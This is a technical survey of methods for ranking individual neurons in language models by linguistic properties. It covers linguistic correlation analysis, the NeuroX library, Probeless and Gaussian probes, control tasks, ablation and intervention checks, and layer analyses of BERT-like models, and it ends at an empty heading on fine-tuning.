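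Researchers often want one ranking for a whole set of tags. The sum of a tag's absolute weights is its weight mass, and the algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues merges the separate lists by shares of this mass. It starts with a small share. For each tag it takes neurons from the top of the list until their weights reach that share of the tag's mass. It pools the neurons from all the tags, adds any new ones to the end of the combined ranking, and repeats the process with a larger share until it reaches 100%. With shares of 50% and then 80%, the example works out as follows:

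| Share | Noun mass needed | Noun neurons | Verb mass needed | Verb neurons | New in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 (mass 0.9) | 0.70 | 2 (mass 0.7) | 1 and 2 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1, 2 (mass 1.5) | 1.12 | 2, 3 (mass 1.2) | 3 |

Neurons 1 and 2 share first place and neuron 3 comes last. The algorithm doesn't order neurons that enter at the same step, so smaller steps give a finer ranking.

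Every tag influences the ranking equally, no matter how rare it is or how badly the probe predicts it. At each step, interjections contribute their highest-weighted neurons just as nouns do. The ranking also depends on the scale of each neuron's values, because a neuron with values ten times larger than another's needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. Further training could therefore lower a neuron's rank just by enlarging its values, unless the researchers first rescale all neurons' values to a common range.

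Dalvi and colleagues also used weight mass to count the salient neurons for each tag, taking the top neurons that together hold 25% of the mass. In their translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each had several dozen, while question adverbs such as "where" had fewer than ten and the names of the months only a couple. They conclude that the models spread information about open word classes, which have many members, over more neurons. However, the count also depends on the L1 penalty, since a stronger penalty concentrates the mass in fewer neurons.

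Comparing the top-ranked neurons for different tags shows whether the tags share neurons. Some neurons ranked highly for all forms of adjectives, and others only for comparatives or superlatives. The same comparison also works between two models trained from the same checkpoint.

### Two checks on the ranking

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings by ablation, which means disabling neurons and measuring the loss in performance. In one check, they kept a chosen share of the neurons, set the rest to zero in the test data, and reran the trained probe unchanged. In the other, they trained a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. Both checks compared neurons from the top of the ranking with the same number from the bottom.

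The translation model was a two-layer LSTM that read sentences in both directions, and the analysis covered the 2,000 neurons of its encoder. The language model read in one direction only. With 10% of the neurons, the probes reached these accuracies:

| Model and labels | All neurons | Others zeroed: top | Others zeroed: bottom | Retrained: top | Retrained: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, French part of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
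| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Translation, German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, French part of speech | 92.4 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, English semantic tags | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
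| Language model, German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

The top neurons outperform the bottom ones in every case. This is almost inevitable in the zeroing check, because the probe's scores are sums of weights times values and the bottom neurons have the smallest weights. A large gap confirms that the merging algorithm works and that the probe generalizes to new words, but it is only weak evidence of what the low-ranked neurons contain.

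Retraining is more informative because the new probe can give the bottom neurons larger weights. On English part of speech in the translation model, retraining raises accuracy with the bottom 10% of neurons from 15.8% to 80.6%. Accuracy with the bottom 20% reaches 87.2%, four points below the top 20%. Most of the information is therefore available in the neurons that LCA ranks last. The ranking shows which neurons were most useful to the probe when it was trained on all of them.

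The accuracies look less impressive beside a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, regardless of the sentence. This baseline scores 91.6% on the English part-of-speech test. The probe on all the translation model's neurons scores 1.9 points higher, but the probe retrained on the top 20% scores slightly lower, at 91.2%. Dalvi and colleagues report that their probes beat the baseline in every case except French part of speech in the language model, but their table shows a second exception, French morphology in the translation model (88.0% against 89.5%). A probe can thus score well largely by recognising individual words. Selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, helps to detect this.

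After retraining, the gap between the top and bottom neurons averages 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model distributes information more widely, but add that the difference in architecture could explain the result. The language model is one-directional, which suggests that it has only half as many neurons, so 10% of them would also be a smaller set.

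Both checks concern the probe. To test the models themselves, Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons inside the translation model and measured the quality of its output in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. For a ranking that ignored linguistic labels, they scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in separately trained models of the same kind. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. The LCA rankings for part of speech and semantic tags fell in between. Their top neurons therefore play some part in translation, though they aren't the ones the model depends on most. A drop in BLEU can't show whether the model used those neurons for grammar or for something else.

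### Choosing the penalties automatically

Durrani and colleagues kept the probe and the ranking algorithm but found that choosing the penalties by hand was cumbersome and prone to error. They replaced it with a search for the pair of values that gives the highest score

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\alpha(A_t-A_b)-\beta(A_z-A_l)$$

$A_t$ and $A_b$ are the probe's accuracies when only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, respectively, keep their values. With all neurons included, $A_z$ is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy of the probe with the penalties being tested. The score increases with the gap between $A_t$ and $A_b$ and decreases with the accuracy lost to the penalties. Durrani and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5.

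Suppose the probe has an accuracy of 96% without penalties. A weak pair of penalties lowers it to 95.5%, with 85% for the top neurons and 20% for the bottom ones, so the score is 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 32.25. A strong pair lowers it to 90%, with 88% for the top neurons and 15% for the bottom ones, so the score is 0.5 × 73 − 0.5 × 6 = 33.5. The search would pick the strong pair, even though the probe loses six points of accuracy, because equal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of separation between the top and bottom neurons.

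Durrani and colleagues select the penalties for a wide gap and then report the gap, on separate test data, as evidence that the ranking works, so some of the gap comes from the selection. The search could also distort a comparison between a standard and an adversarial model. If it resulted in a stronger L1 penalty for the adversarial model, that model would seem to keep each property in fewer neurons, even if its vectors had hardly changed. Using the same penalties for both models avoids this.

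Durrani and colleagues also added a random selection of neurons to the zeroing check. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, the top 20% of neurons gave 90.16% accuracy, a random 20% gave 28.45% and the bottom 20% gave 16.86%. For the harder tags describing how words combine into phrases, the figures were 75.13%, 71.11% and 59.13%. The top neurons did only slightly better than random ones on these harder tags, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to information spread redundantly across the network.

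Their other addition is a procedure for finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons. It trains a probe on all the neurons, ranks them, and retrains on the top $N$, raising $N$ by 1% of the network at a time until the accuracy is within a set margin of the accuracy with all the neurons. A margin of 0.5 points gave the figure of 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging in BERT, which fell to 250 with a margin of 2 points. Such counts are useful for comparing models under identical settings, but they aren't fixed properties of a model.

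### NeuroX, from visual tool to library

The code for LCA is part of NeuroX, an open-source toolkit that began as an interactive program. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes how a user could pick a ranking, see a neuron's values coloured over a sentence, and read the words that activate it most. The user could also set a neuron to zero or another value and watch the translation change. Besides LCA, the program offered the cross-model ranking and simpler single-model rankings, such as one based on how much each neuron's value varies. The 2018 paper describes the program as usable with any neural model, but Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani wrote in 2023 that the old version had supported only one translation library and one method of interpreting neurons.

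By then, NeuroX had been rebuilt as a Python library that works with the models in Hugging Face's widely used transformers collection. Its data module extracts the activations, merges word pieces and matches each word with its label. Each word has 9,984 activation values of 4 bytes each, which take up about 40 kilobytes, so a million words need about 40 gigabytes. The library can halve this by saving the values at half precision.

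For properties without a labelled corpus, the data module can create labels from a word list, a search pattern or a short function. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani give the example of marking every word that ends in "-ing". This rule would also mark "king" and "thing", so the probe would identify neurons that respond to the spelling rather than to gerunds.

The interpretation module ranks the neurons. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani count six methods in it, but their table lists five, as does a poster from the same year, *An open-source library for neuron interpretation*. One of the five is the linear probe, which comes in three variants, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both. The variant with both is linguistic correlation analysis (LCA). The other four are a Gaussian probe and three methods that train no classifier: IoU Probe, Mean Select and Probeless. Probeless comes from *On the Pitfalls of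 Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021).

The same module can remove redundant neurons before the ranking. It groups neurons whose values are strongly correlated and keeps one at random from each group. This works better for studying a single model than for comparing two, because the random choice could keep different neurons in each model and make their rankings look less similar than they are.

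The analysis module runs the ablation checks, computes selectivity and measures how far the rankings from different methods agree. It also lists the words with the highest values for a neuron. For neuron 249 in BERT's layer 0, which the library links to gerunds, the top five words are "requiring", "eliminating", "creates", "citing" and "happening". All but "creates" fit that label.

### A run from activations to a ranked list

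A run begins with `extract_representations`, which passes the text through the model and saves the activations. `load_data` reads the words and their labels, and `create_tensors` turns everything into a table `X` of neuron values and a list `y` of tag numbers, along with a dictionary, here called `class_to_idx`, that maps tag names to numbers. After the same preparation for training and test data, the rest takes a few lines:

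```python
from neurox.interpretation import ablation, linear_probe

# train the probe with both penalties and test it
probe = linear_probe.train_logistic_regression_probe(
    X_train, y_train, lambda_l1=1e-5, lambda_l2=1e-5)
linear_probe.evaluate_probe(probe, X_test, y_test)

# salient neurons for each tag (25% of weight mass)
_, per_tag = linear_probe.get_top_neurons(probe, 0.25, class_to_idx)

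# one ranking for all tags
ranking, cutoffs = linear_probe.get_neuron_ordering(probe, class_to_idx)

# zeroing check: keep only the top 2,000 neurons
X_top = ablation.zero_out_activations_keep_neurons(X_test, ranking[:2000])
linear_probe.evaluate_probe(probe, X_top, y_test)
```

For the retraining check, the user keeps only the chosen columns with `filter_activations_keep_neurons` and trains a second probe on them. The ranking is a list of column numbers. Columns are ordered by layer, with 768 per layer in BERT-base, so column 4,252 is dimension 412 of layer 5 (5 × 768 + 412), counting from zero.

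Unlike the published method, NeuroX's source code sets both regularization penalties to zero by default, so a user who leaves them out gets plain logistic regression without any warning. Adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every tag changes the absolute values LCA sorts by, but not the predictions. Without penalties, the loss therefore doesn't determine that amount, and the ranking depends partly on the random starting weights.

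The L2 penalty in the code is also the length of the weight vector, whereas the papers use the length squared. Copying the strength $\lambda_2$ from a paper therefore gives a different penalty. For weights with a total length of 20, the squared version pulls each weight towards zero 40 times as hard at the same $\lambda_2$. According to NeuroX's documentation, the difference doesn't matter because $\lambda_2$ can absorb it, but this is true only if the user searches for a new value. The code also averages the prediction loss over a batch of words, whereas the published formula sums it over all words, which further changes the balance between loss and penalties.

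The first step of the combined ranking selects neurons at a share of 0%. Because the code always includes the neuron that reaches the threshold, this step takes the heaviest neuron for each tag. With 45 tags, up to 45 neurons can tie for first place in arbitrary order, so the "top ten" is not a meaningful selection. The variable `cutoffs` marks where each step ends. For a short list of neurons, the rankings for individual tags are safer.

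### Maintenance and other libraries

NeuroX is still available but effectively dormant. Its latest release, version 1.0.9, dates from about 2022, judging by the *neurox* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages. The same page lists the last change to the public code as 4 October 2023. Good First Issue's *fdalvi/NeuroX* page still showed that date in December 2025, with 22 open issues.

The release is older than the 2023 paper, so the standard installation command may not install everything the paper describes. The module list in one edition of the project's documentation omits the Gaussian and IoU methods, which another edition includes. The NeuroX introduction on GitHub still lists control tasks and selectivity as planned features, although Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani describe them as available. Installing from the repository gives the most recent code. Both editions include LCA,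 but extraction could fail with newer versions of the transformers library, which has changed since 2023.

Other software covers parts of the work. Hugging Face's transformers library returns the output of every layer, and PyTorch, the framework underneath, lets users attach functions that read values inside a network. Pyvene, a library from Stanford's language-processing group, supports interventions, which makes it a natural choice for testing whether a model uses the neurons that LCA ranks highly. Pyvene's *Releases* also record support for training probes.

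Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani compared NeuroX with several older toolkits. Captum and LIT mainly trace a prediction back to the input, diagNNose analyses whole representations, Ecco displays neurons, and LM-Debugger lets a user intervene in a running language model. By their account, most such toolkits don't rank neurons by a labelled property such as "past-tense verb", which this report's comparison requires. The two penalties and the ranking algorithm take only a few dozen lines of NeuroX's code, so a researcher can extract activations with a maintained library and copy those lines, correcting the L2 penalty.

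## Testing whether a neuron ranking can be trusted

LCA produces a ranking for any model and any property, so researchers need evidence that the top neurons matter more than the rest. They usually cite the accuracy of a probe that uses only those neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov found that this accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking, so a good probe can be accurate even when the ranking is bad. They also found that accuracy measures only the information a probe can extract, which the model may not use.

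They studied both problems in multilingual BERT (M-BERT) and XLM-R, two transformers pretrained on many languages. Their data covered nine languages, including English, Arabic and Finnish, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and part of speech. Only some attributes were available in each language, so there were 52 language-attribute pairs. They tested each pair in layers 2, 7 and 12, for a total of 156 configurations per model, each with 768 neurons to rank.

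Antverg and Belinkov compared three ranking methods: the Gaussian probe, their own method, Probeless, and LCA with a simpler merging step. For that step, they sorted neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels, so the labels no longer contribute equally.

### The Gaussian probe and Probeless

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that probe weights are an unreliable way to rank neurons, because the weights depend on the penalties used in training, the spread of each neuron's values and correlations between neurons. They preferred to choose neurons by how well a probe predicts with them. This is impractical with an ordinary probe, because each choice requires training a new probe for every remaining candidate. Choosing 50 of 768 neurons one at a time takes about 38,400 training runs.

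Their Gaussian probe needs only one. For each value $v$ of an attribute, such as past or present tense, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of the words with that value. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value for a new word vector $h$:

$$p(v\mid h)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h\mid\mu_{v'},\Sigma_{v'})}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the frequency of the value, $\mu_v$ the mean vector and $\Sigma_v$ the covariance matrix. Deleting some neurons' entries from $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ leaves a probe that works for the remaining neurons without retraining. The ranking starts with the neuron that alone predicts best on held-out words, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most in combination with those already chosen. Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 dimensions in M-BERT's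 last layer were enough for an average attribute.

Probeless trains no classifier. It computes the mean vector $q(z)$ of all words with label $z$, and scores every neuron by how far its means lie apart:

$$r=\sum_{z,z'}\lvert q(z)-q(z')\rvert$$

Take three invented neurons and two labels:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on past-tense verbs | 0.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean on present-tense verbs | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
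| Difference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Probeless ranks the neurons 3, 1, 2. (Its formula counts each pair of labels twice, which doubles every score but doesn't change the order.) Now suppose that the standard deviation within each tense is 0.2 for neuron 1 and 3 for neuron 3. A value of 0.7 on neuron 1 is then one standard deviation from the past-tense mean and three from the present-tense mean. If both tenses are equally common, the Gaussian probe gives past tense a probability of 98%. For neuron 3, even a value of 3.0, which is exactly the past-tense mean, gives past tense a probability of only 53%. The Gaussian method would therefore rank neuron 1 first.

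The scale of a neuron's values affects the ranking methods differently. If further training doubles all of a neuron's values, the difference between its means also doubles, so the neuron rises in the Probeless ranking. It tends to fall in the LCA ranking because it needs a smaller weight. The Gaussian ranking should hardly change. When a neuron ranks differently in a standard and an adversarial model, a second ranking method can help show whether only the neuron's scale has changed.

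### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the probe from that of the ranking by pairing each of two probes, LCA's linear probe and the Gaussian probe, with seven rankings: those from the three methods, the reverse of each, and a random order. They trained each probe on increasing numbers of neurons from the top of each ranking, up to 150.

In almost half of the 156 configurations, every proper ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. The remaining configurations followed two other patterns. In one, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In the other, the Gaussian probe failed early, sometimes falling below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and the linear probe was more accurate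 with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe was with its best one. In both patterns, judging the rankings by these accuracies would have favored a deliberately bad ranking over a good one.

The early failures come from assuming that neurons' values follow a normal distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had noted that this assumption often doesn't hold, and that their estimates of the available information could therefore fall as they added neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also found that the Gaussian probe did well with 10 dimensions but fell far behind its own probes as the number grew.

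Comparing rankings with the same probe gives more reason to trust them. Each probe was significantly more accurate with a proper ranking than with a random one, and significantly less accurate with a reversed ranking than with a random one. All three methods therefore tend to rank informative neurons above uninformative ones. The linear probe even did better with the Gaussian ranking than with LCA's when it used few neurons, although LCA's ranking worked better for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third in accuracy.

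Probes can also do well with randomly chosen neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on activations from a single BERT layer to tell words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. The average accuracy was 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. The top 100 neurons from Probeless gave 96%, which is not strong evidence for the ranking on its own, since 100 random neurons did almost as well.

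### Control tasks and memorised words

Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage comes from memorising which tag goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do this by giving every word type a random tag and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If "dog" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the corpus gets that tag. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

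They tested probes on ELMo, an LSTM-based model that preceded BERT, and on a version whose context layer had random weights.

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained context layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

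On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer learns random tags nearly as well as real ones. The linear probe's results matter more for comparing models. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is barely better than an untrained one and slightly worse than the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and the untrained one, which helps the probe. Adversarial training could likewise change a probe's accuracy by making words easier or harder to identify, even if the grammatical information stays the same.

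Probes can memorise part-of-speech tags especially easily because pronouns, determiners and other function words form small closed sets, recur constantly and rarely change their tag. Antverg and Belinkov made memorisation harder by dropping labels with fewer than 100 word types, but many function words remained in the part-of-speech data. In most part-of-speech configurations, the Gaussian probe outperformed the linear probe even when it used bad rankings. With more than a few neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every configuration, whichever ranking it used.

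*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because random tags don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to such a task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out tags by prompting the model scored 94.28% on real tags and 74.48% on random ones, making it the least selective method tested. Another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite, and the paper questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which needs less tuning.

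These objections are strongest when researchers compare different kinds of probe. Selectivity remains a useful check when they apply the same linear probe to two versions of BERT, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as the standard baseline. But the control has to match the shortcut that researchers are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could exploit position.

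### Whether the model uses the neurons

For their second problem, Antverg and Belinkov changed the model's top-ranked neurons and recorded which words it then predicted. They left the input words visible, so the model mostly reproduces them when its neurons are unchanged.

Zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in either of the other two layers, did not raise the error rate, whichever ranking was used to select them. Once 600 or 700 were zeroed, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those from the top.

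They then shifted the neurons towards the values typical of another label, an intervention they call translation. To turn a word with label $z$ into one with label $z'$, they replaced each selected neuron's value $h_i$ with

$$h_i+\alpha_i\,\big(q(z')_i-q(z)_i\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ was 8 for the top neuron and fell to 0 down the list. A coefficient of 1 would move the average word to the other label's mean, so the edit pushed the top neurons' values far past it. A prediction counted as a success if it kept the lemma but changed the attribute, such as "made" for "makes" in a test of tense. "Prepared" didn't count because it is a different verb, nor did "make", which isn't in the past tense.

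In layer 2 of M-BERT, translating 50 neurons chosen with Probeless for Spanish gender changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the predictions and produced no successes. The table shows success rates in layer 12 at the point where translating more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets. The last two rows are for BERT-base, which was trained only on English.

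| Model and attribute | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT, English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| M-BERT, English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| M-BERT, Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| XLM-R, English tense | 35% (50) | 15% (130) | 19% (50) |
| XLM-R, Spanish gender | 39% (60) | 30% (140) | 36% (20) |
| English BERT, tense | 59% (40) | 55% (70) | 55% (30) |
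| English BERT, number | 17% (110) | 8% (60) | 22% (90) |

Of the 24 M-BERT results for English, Spanish and French, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 and LCA in five. In XLM-R, Probeless led in 11, LCA led in eight, and they tied in five. The Gaussian ranking, which found the best small sets for probing, was usually the weakest here. Neurons that are good for reading out an attribute are therefore not always the best for changing it.

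Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. However, the test favours Probeless. Translation shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences, so its neurons are shifted the most. This may also explain why Probeless caused more unwanted changes than the other methods. LCA has no such advantage, which makes its near ties more impressive. Shifting randomly selected neurons changed few predictions, and using reversed rankings changed almost none, so the effect does depend on which neurons are shifted.

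The models in these experiments were pretrained ones reproducing visible words, so a fine-tuned sentiment classifier needs its own test.

### Comparing ranking methods by vote

No one knows the correct ranking of BERT's neurons, so Fan and colleagues measured how much ranking methods agree, assuming that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared LCA, Probeless and the Gaussian method with Lasso, Ridge and IoU. Lasso and Ridge use LCA's linear probe with only the L1 or only the L2 penalty, respectively. IoU measures how closely a neuron's high values coincide with the words that have a given tag.

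They scored agreement between methods in two ways. AvgOverlap compares a method's list of neurons with each other method's list, divides the number of neurons the two lists share by the number that appear in either, and averages the results. Two top-ten lists with five neurons in common score 5/15, or 0.33. NeuronVote takes order into account by giving each neuron points for its position in the methods' lists. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and a method's score is its overlap with that list.

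These are the results for part-of-speech tags in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote, layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.391 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.496 | 0.545 | 0.395 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.332 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.343 | 0.380 | 0.348 |
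| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.183 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

Fan and colleagues rank Probeless first, with LCA and Lasso next. In layers 1 and 6 of BERT, the three methods score almost the same, and for semantic tags LCA scores higher than Probeless in both layers. Probeless leads because of layer 12, where LCA's score drops sharply. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to strong correlations between neurons in this last layer. Researchers who study fine-tuning often examine the last layers, so they should be cautious about relying on LCA alone there.

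This kind of vote gives higher scores to methods that resemble each other. Three of the six methods are versions of one linear probe, and LCA and Lasso share up to 64% of their top neurons, so each raises the other's score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can skew the result and that a method which finds different but valid neurons will score badly. The Gaussian method may have scored low for this reason, although its weak intervention results count against this explanation. LCA's overlap of up to 66% with Probeless is better evidence for LCA than its overlap with Lasso, because Probeless doesn't use a probe.

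### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use stronger controls to test whether models rely on particular neurons. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on units in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. A unit's pre-activation is its value before the activation function. The original transformer's function turned every negative value into zero, but the smoother functions in these models keep part of it. Kong and colleagues picked the 1% of units in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, and set only the negative pre-activations of those units to zero.

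This small change clearly reduced the models' ability to prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, while the same change to randomly chosen units had little effect. To check whether they had simply damaged the model in general, Kong and colleagues disabled negative values in 20 to 50% of the most normally distributed units, enough to harm next-word prediction as much as the original change had. This left grammar largely intact but raised Llama's error rate on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the original change.

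Describing a neuron only by the words that give it its highest values would miss a role of this kind. The result also adds to doubts about the Gaussian probe, because the units that mattered for grammar fit its assumption least well. Both points still need testing on the dimensions of BERT's layer outputs, which are a different kind of neuron.

Interventions can also mislead. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) criticise distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction in a model's vectors until changing it has the effect the researchers expect. They cite earlier experiments by other groups showing that the method can succeed even in networks with random weights, which have learned no grammar. Their criticism applies to any intervention that researchers optimise for the effect they want to demonstrate, though it doesn't concern neuron rankings directly.

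An alternative, called perturbation, is to fine-tune a model on one altered example and see where else its predictions change. If the model learns to replace "taller" with "tall", for instance, the change should spread to other comparatives more than to nouns like "teacher". The method scored 0.889 at separating these two kinds of word in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and 0.518 in an untrained copy, where 0.5 is chance. It avoids false positives well, but it can't show which neurons are involved. It is unrelated to the perturbation of word vectors in adversarial training.

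### A checklist for comparing two models

A comparison of neurons in a standard and an adversarial model is much easier to trust if it includes five checks:

- A control task. Give both models the same random tags and compare selectivity as well as accuracy.
- A random-ranking baseline. Retrain the probe on several random sets of the same size, for each model.
- Several seeds. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13, but two standard models from the same checkpoint will probably share many more, and that overlap is the one to compare with.
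- A second ranking method. Probeless is cheap to run and reacts to changes of scale in the opposite direction to LCA, so a shift that appears in both rankings is unlikely to come from scale alone.
- An intervention. Shift the top neurons in both models, compare the effect with that of equally large shifts in random neurons, and measure it on the task the models were trained for.

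## What neurons encode before and after ordinary fine-tuning

Standard fine-tuning also changes a model's neurons, so if the neurons of a standard and an adversarial model differ, either model may have changed more from the pretrained checkpoint. Most of what we know about the effect of standard fine-tuning on neurons comes from one group of researchers, who applied LCA to pretrained models and to the same kinds of model after fine-tuning.

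### How many neurons a pretrained model needs

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues compared BERT and XLNet with ELMo and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. They used four sets of labels: part-of-speech tags, CCG tags, semantic tags and chunk tags. The demanding CCG tags describe how each word combines with its neighbours. Semantic tags mark kinds of meaning, such as a person or a location. Chunk tags divide a sentence into short phrases. In "the city", for example, "the" is tagged B-NP because it begins a noun phrase, and "city" is tagged I-NP because it continues one.

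The table shows how many top neurons a retrained probe needed to come within half a point of its accuracy with all of them:

| Labels | Tags in the set | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic | 73 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunks | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
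| CCG | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Labels that depend mostly on the word itself need fewer neurons than labels that depend on sentence structure. Chunking has the fewest tags but needs two and a half times as many neurons as part of speech in BERT, so the size of the tag set doesn't explain the difference. Differences in how the probes were trained may explain some of it. For BERT and XLNet, the L1 penalty selected by automatic search was ten times weaker for chunking than for part of speech, and a hundred times weaker for CCG. A weaker L1 penalty spreads the weight over more neurons. The chunking probe also had about a quarter as many training sentences.

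A probe trained on fewer neurons is less able to memorise words. With all of BERT's neurons, the part-of-speech probe had a selectivity (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones) of 14.45, so it got about 82% of the random tags right. With the top 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.68 and accuracy on random tags fell to about 64%, while accuracy on real tags hardly changed.

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, added RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture but was pretrained differently. They found that determiners and numbers needed as few as 10 neurons, while nouns and verbs needed many more. They also retrained probes on neurons that LCA had not selected. For part of speech in BERT, the top 5% of neurons gave 95.92% accuracy, a random 5% gave 94.12% and the bottom 5% gave 93.20%. Many other sets of neurons would therefore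 do nearly as well as a minimal set, and the later comparison with fine-tuned models depends on this redundancy.

### Which layers hold the salient neurons

To locate a property, Durrani and colleagues trained one probe on all the layers together and counted how many of its top neurons came from each layer. Separate probes for each layer often score nearly the same in neighbouring layers, whereas a joint probe must weight some neurons more than others. The counts therefore separate the layers more clearly, but they may exaggerate the difference. Each transformer layer only adjusts the vector from the layer below, so neighbouring layers can contain near copies of the same neuron, and a small advantage may determine which copy gets the weight.

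In XLNet and T-ELMo, the top neurons for part of speech came mainly from the lower layers, and those for CCG from the final ones. The 2023 analysis also covered suffixes, whose neurons were mostly in the first two layers of each model. BERT followed the same order more loosely. All its layers contributed neurons for part of speech, and layers 4 to 7 contributed the most for semantic tags. The middle and upper layers contributed more for chunking, and the final layers contributed more for CCG.

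Durrani and colleagues inferred that XLNet's neurons are more specialised than BERT's because XLNet needed far fewer neurons for each tag, although both models needed the same total. For example, if two tags need 20 different neurons between them, they share none when each needs 10, but must share 10 when each needs 15. Both models had the same penalties for part of speech, so the penalties can't explain the difference there.

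### Layer by layer after fine-tuning

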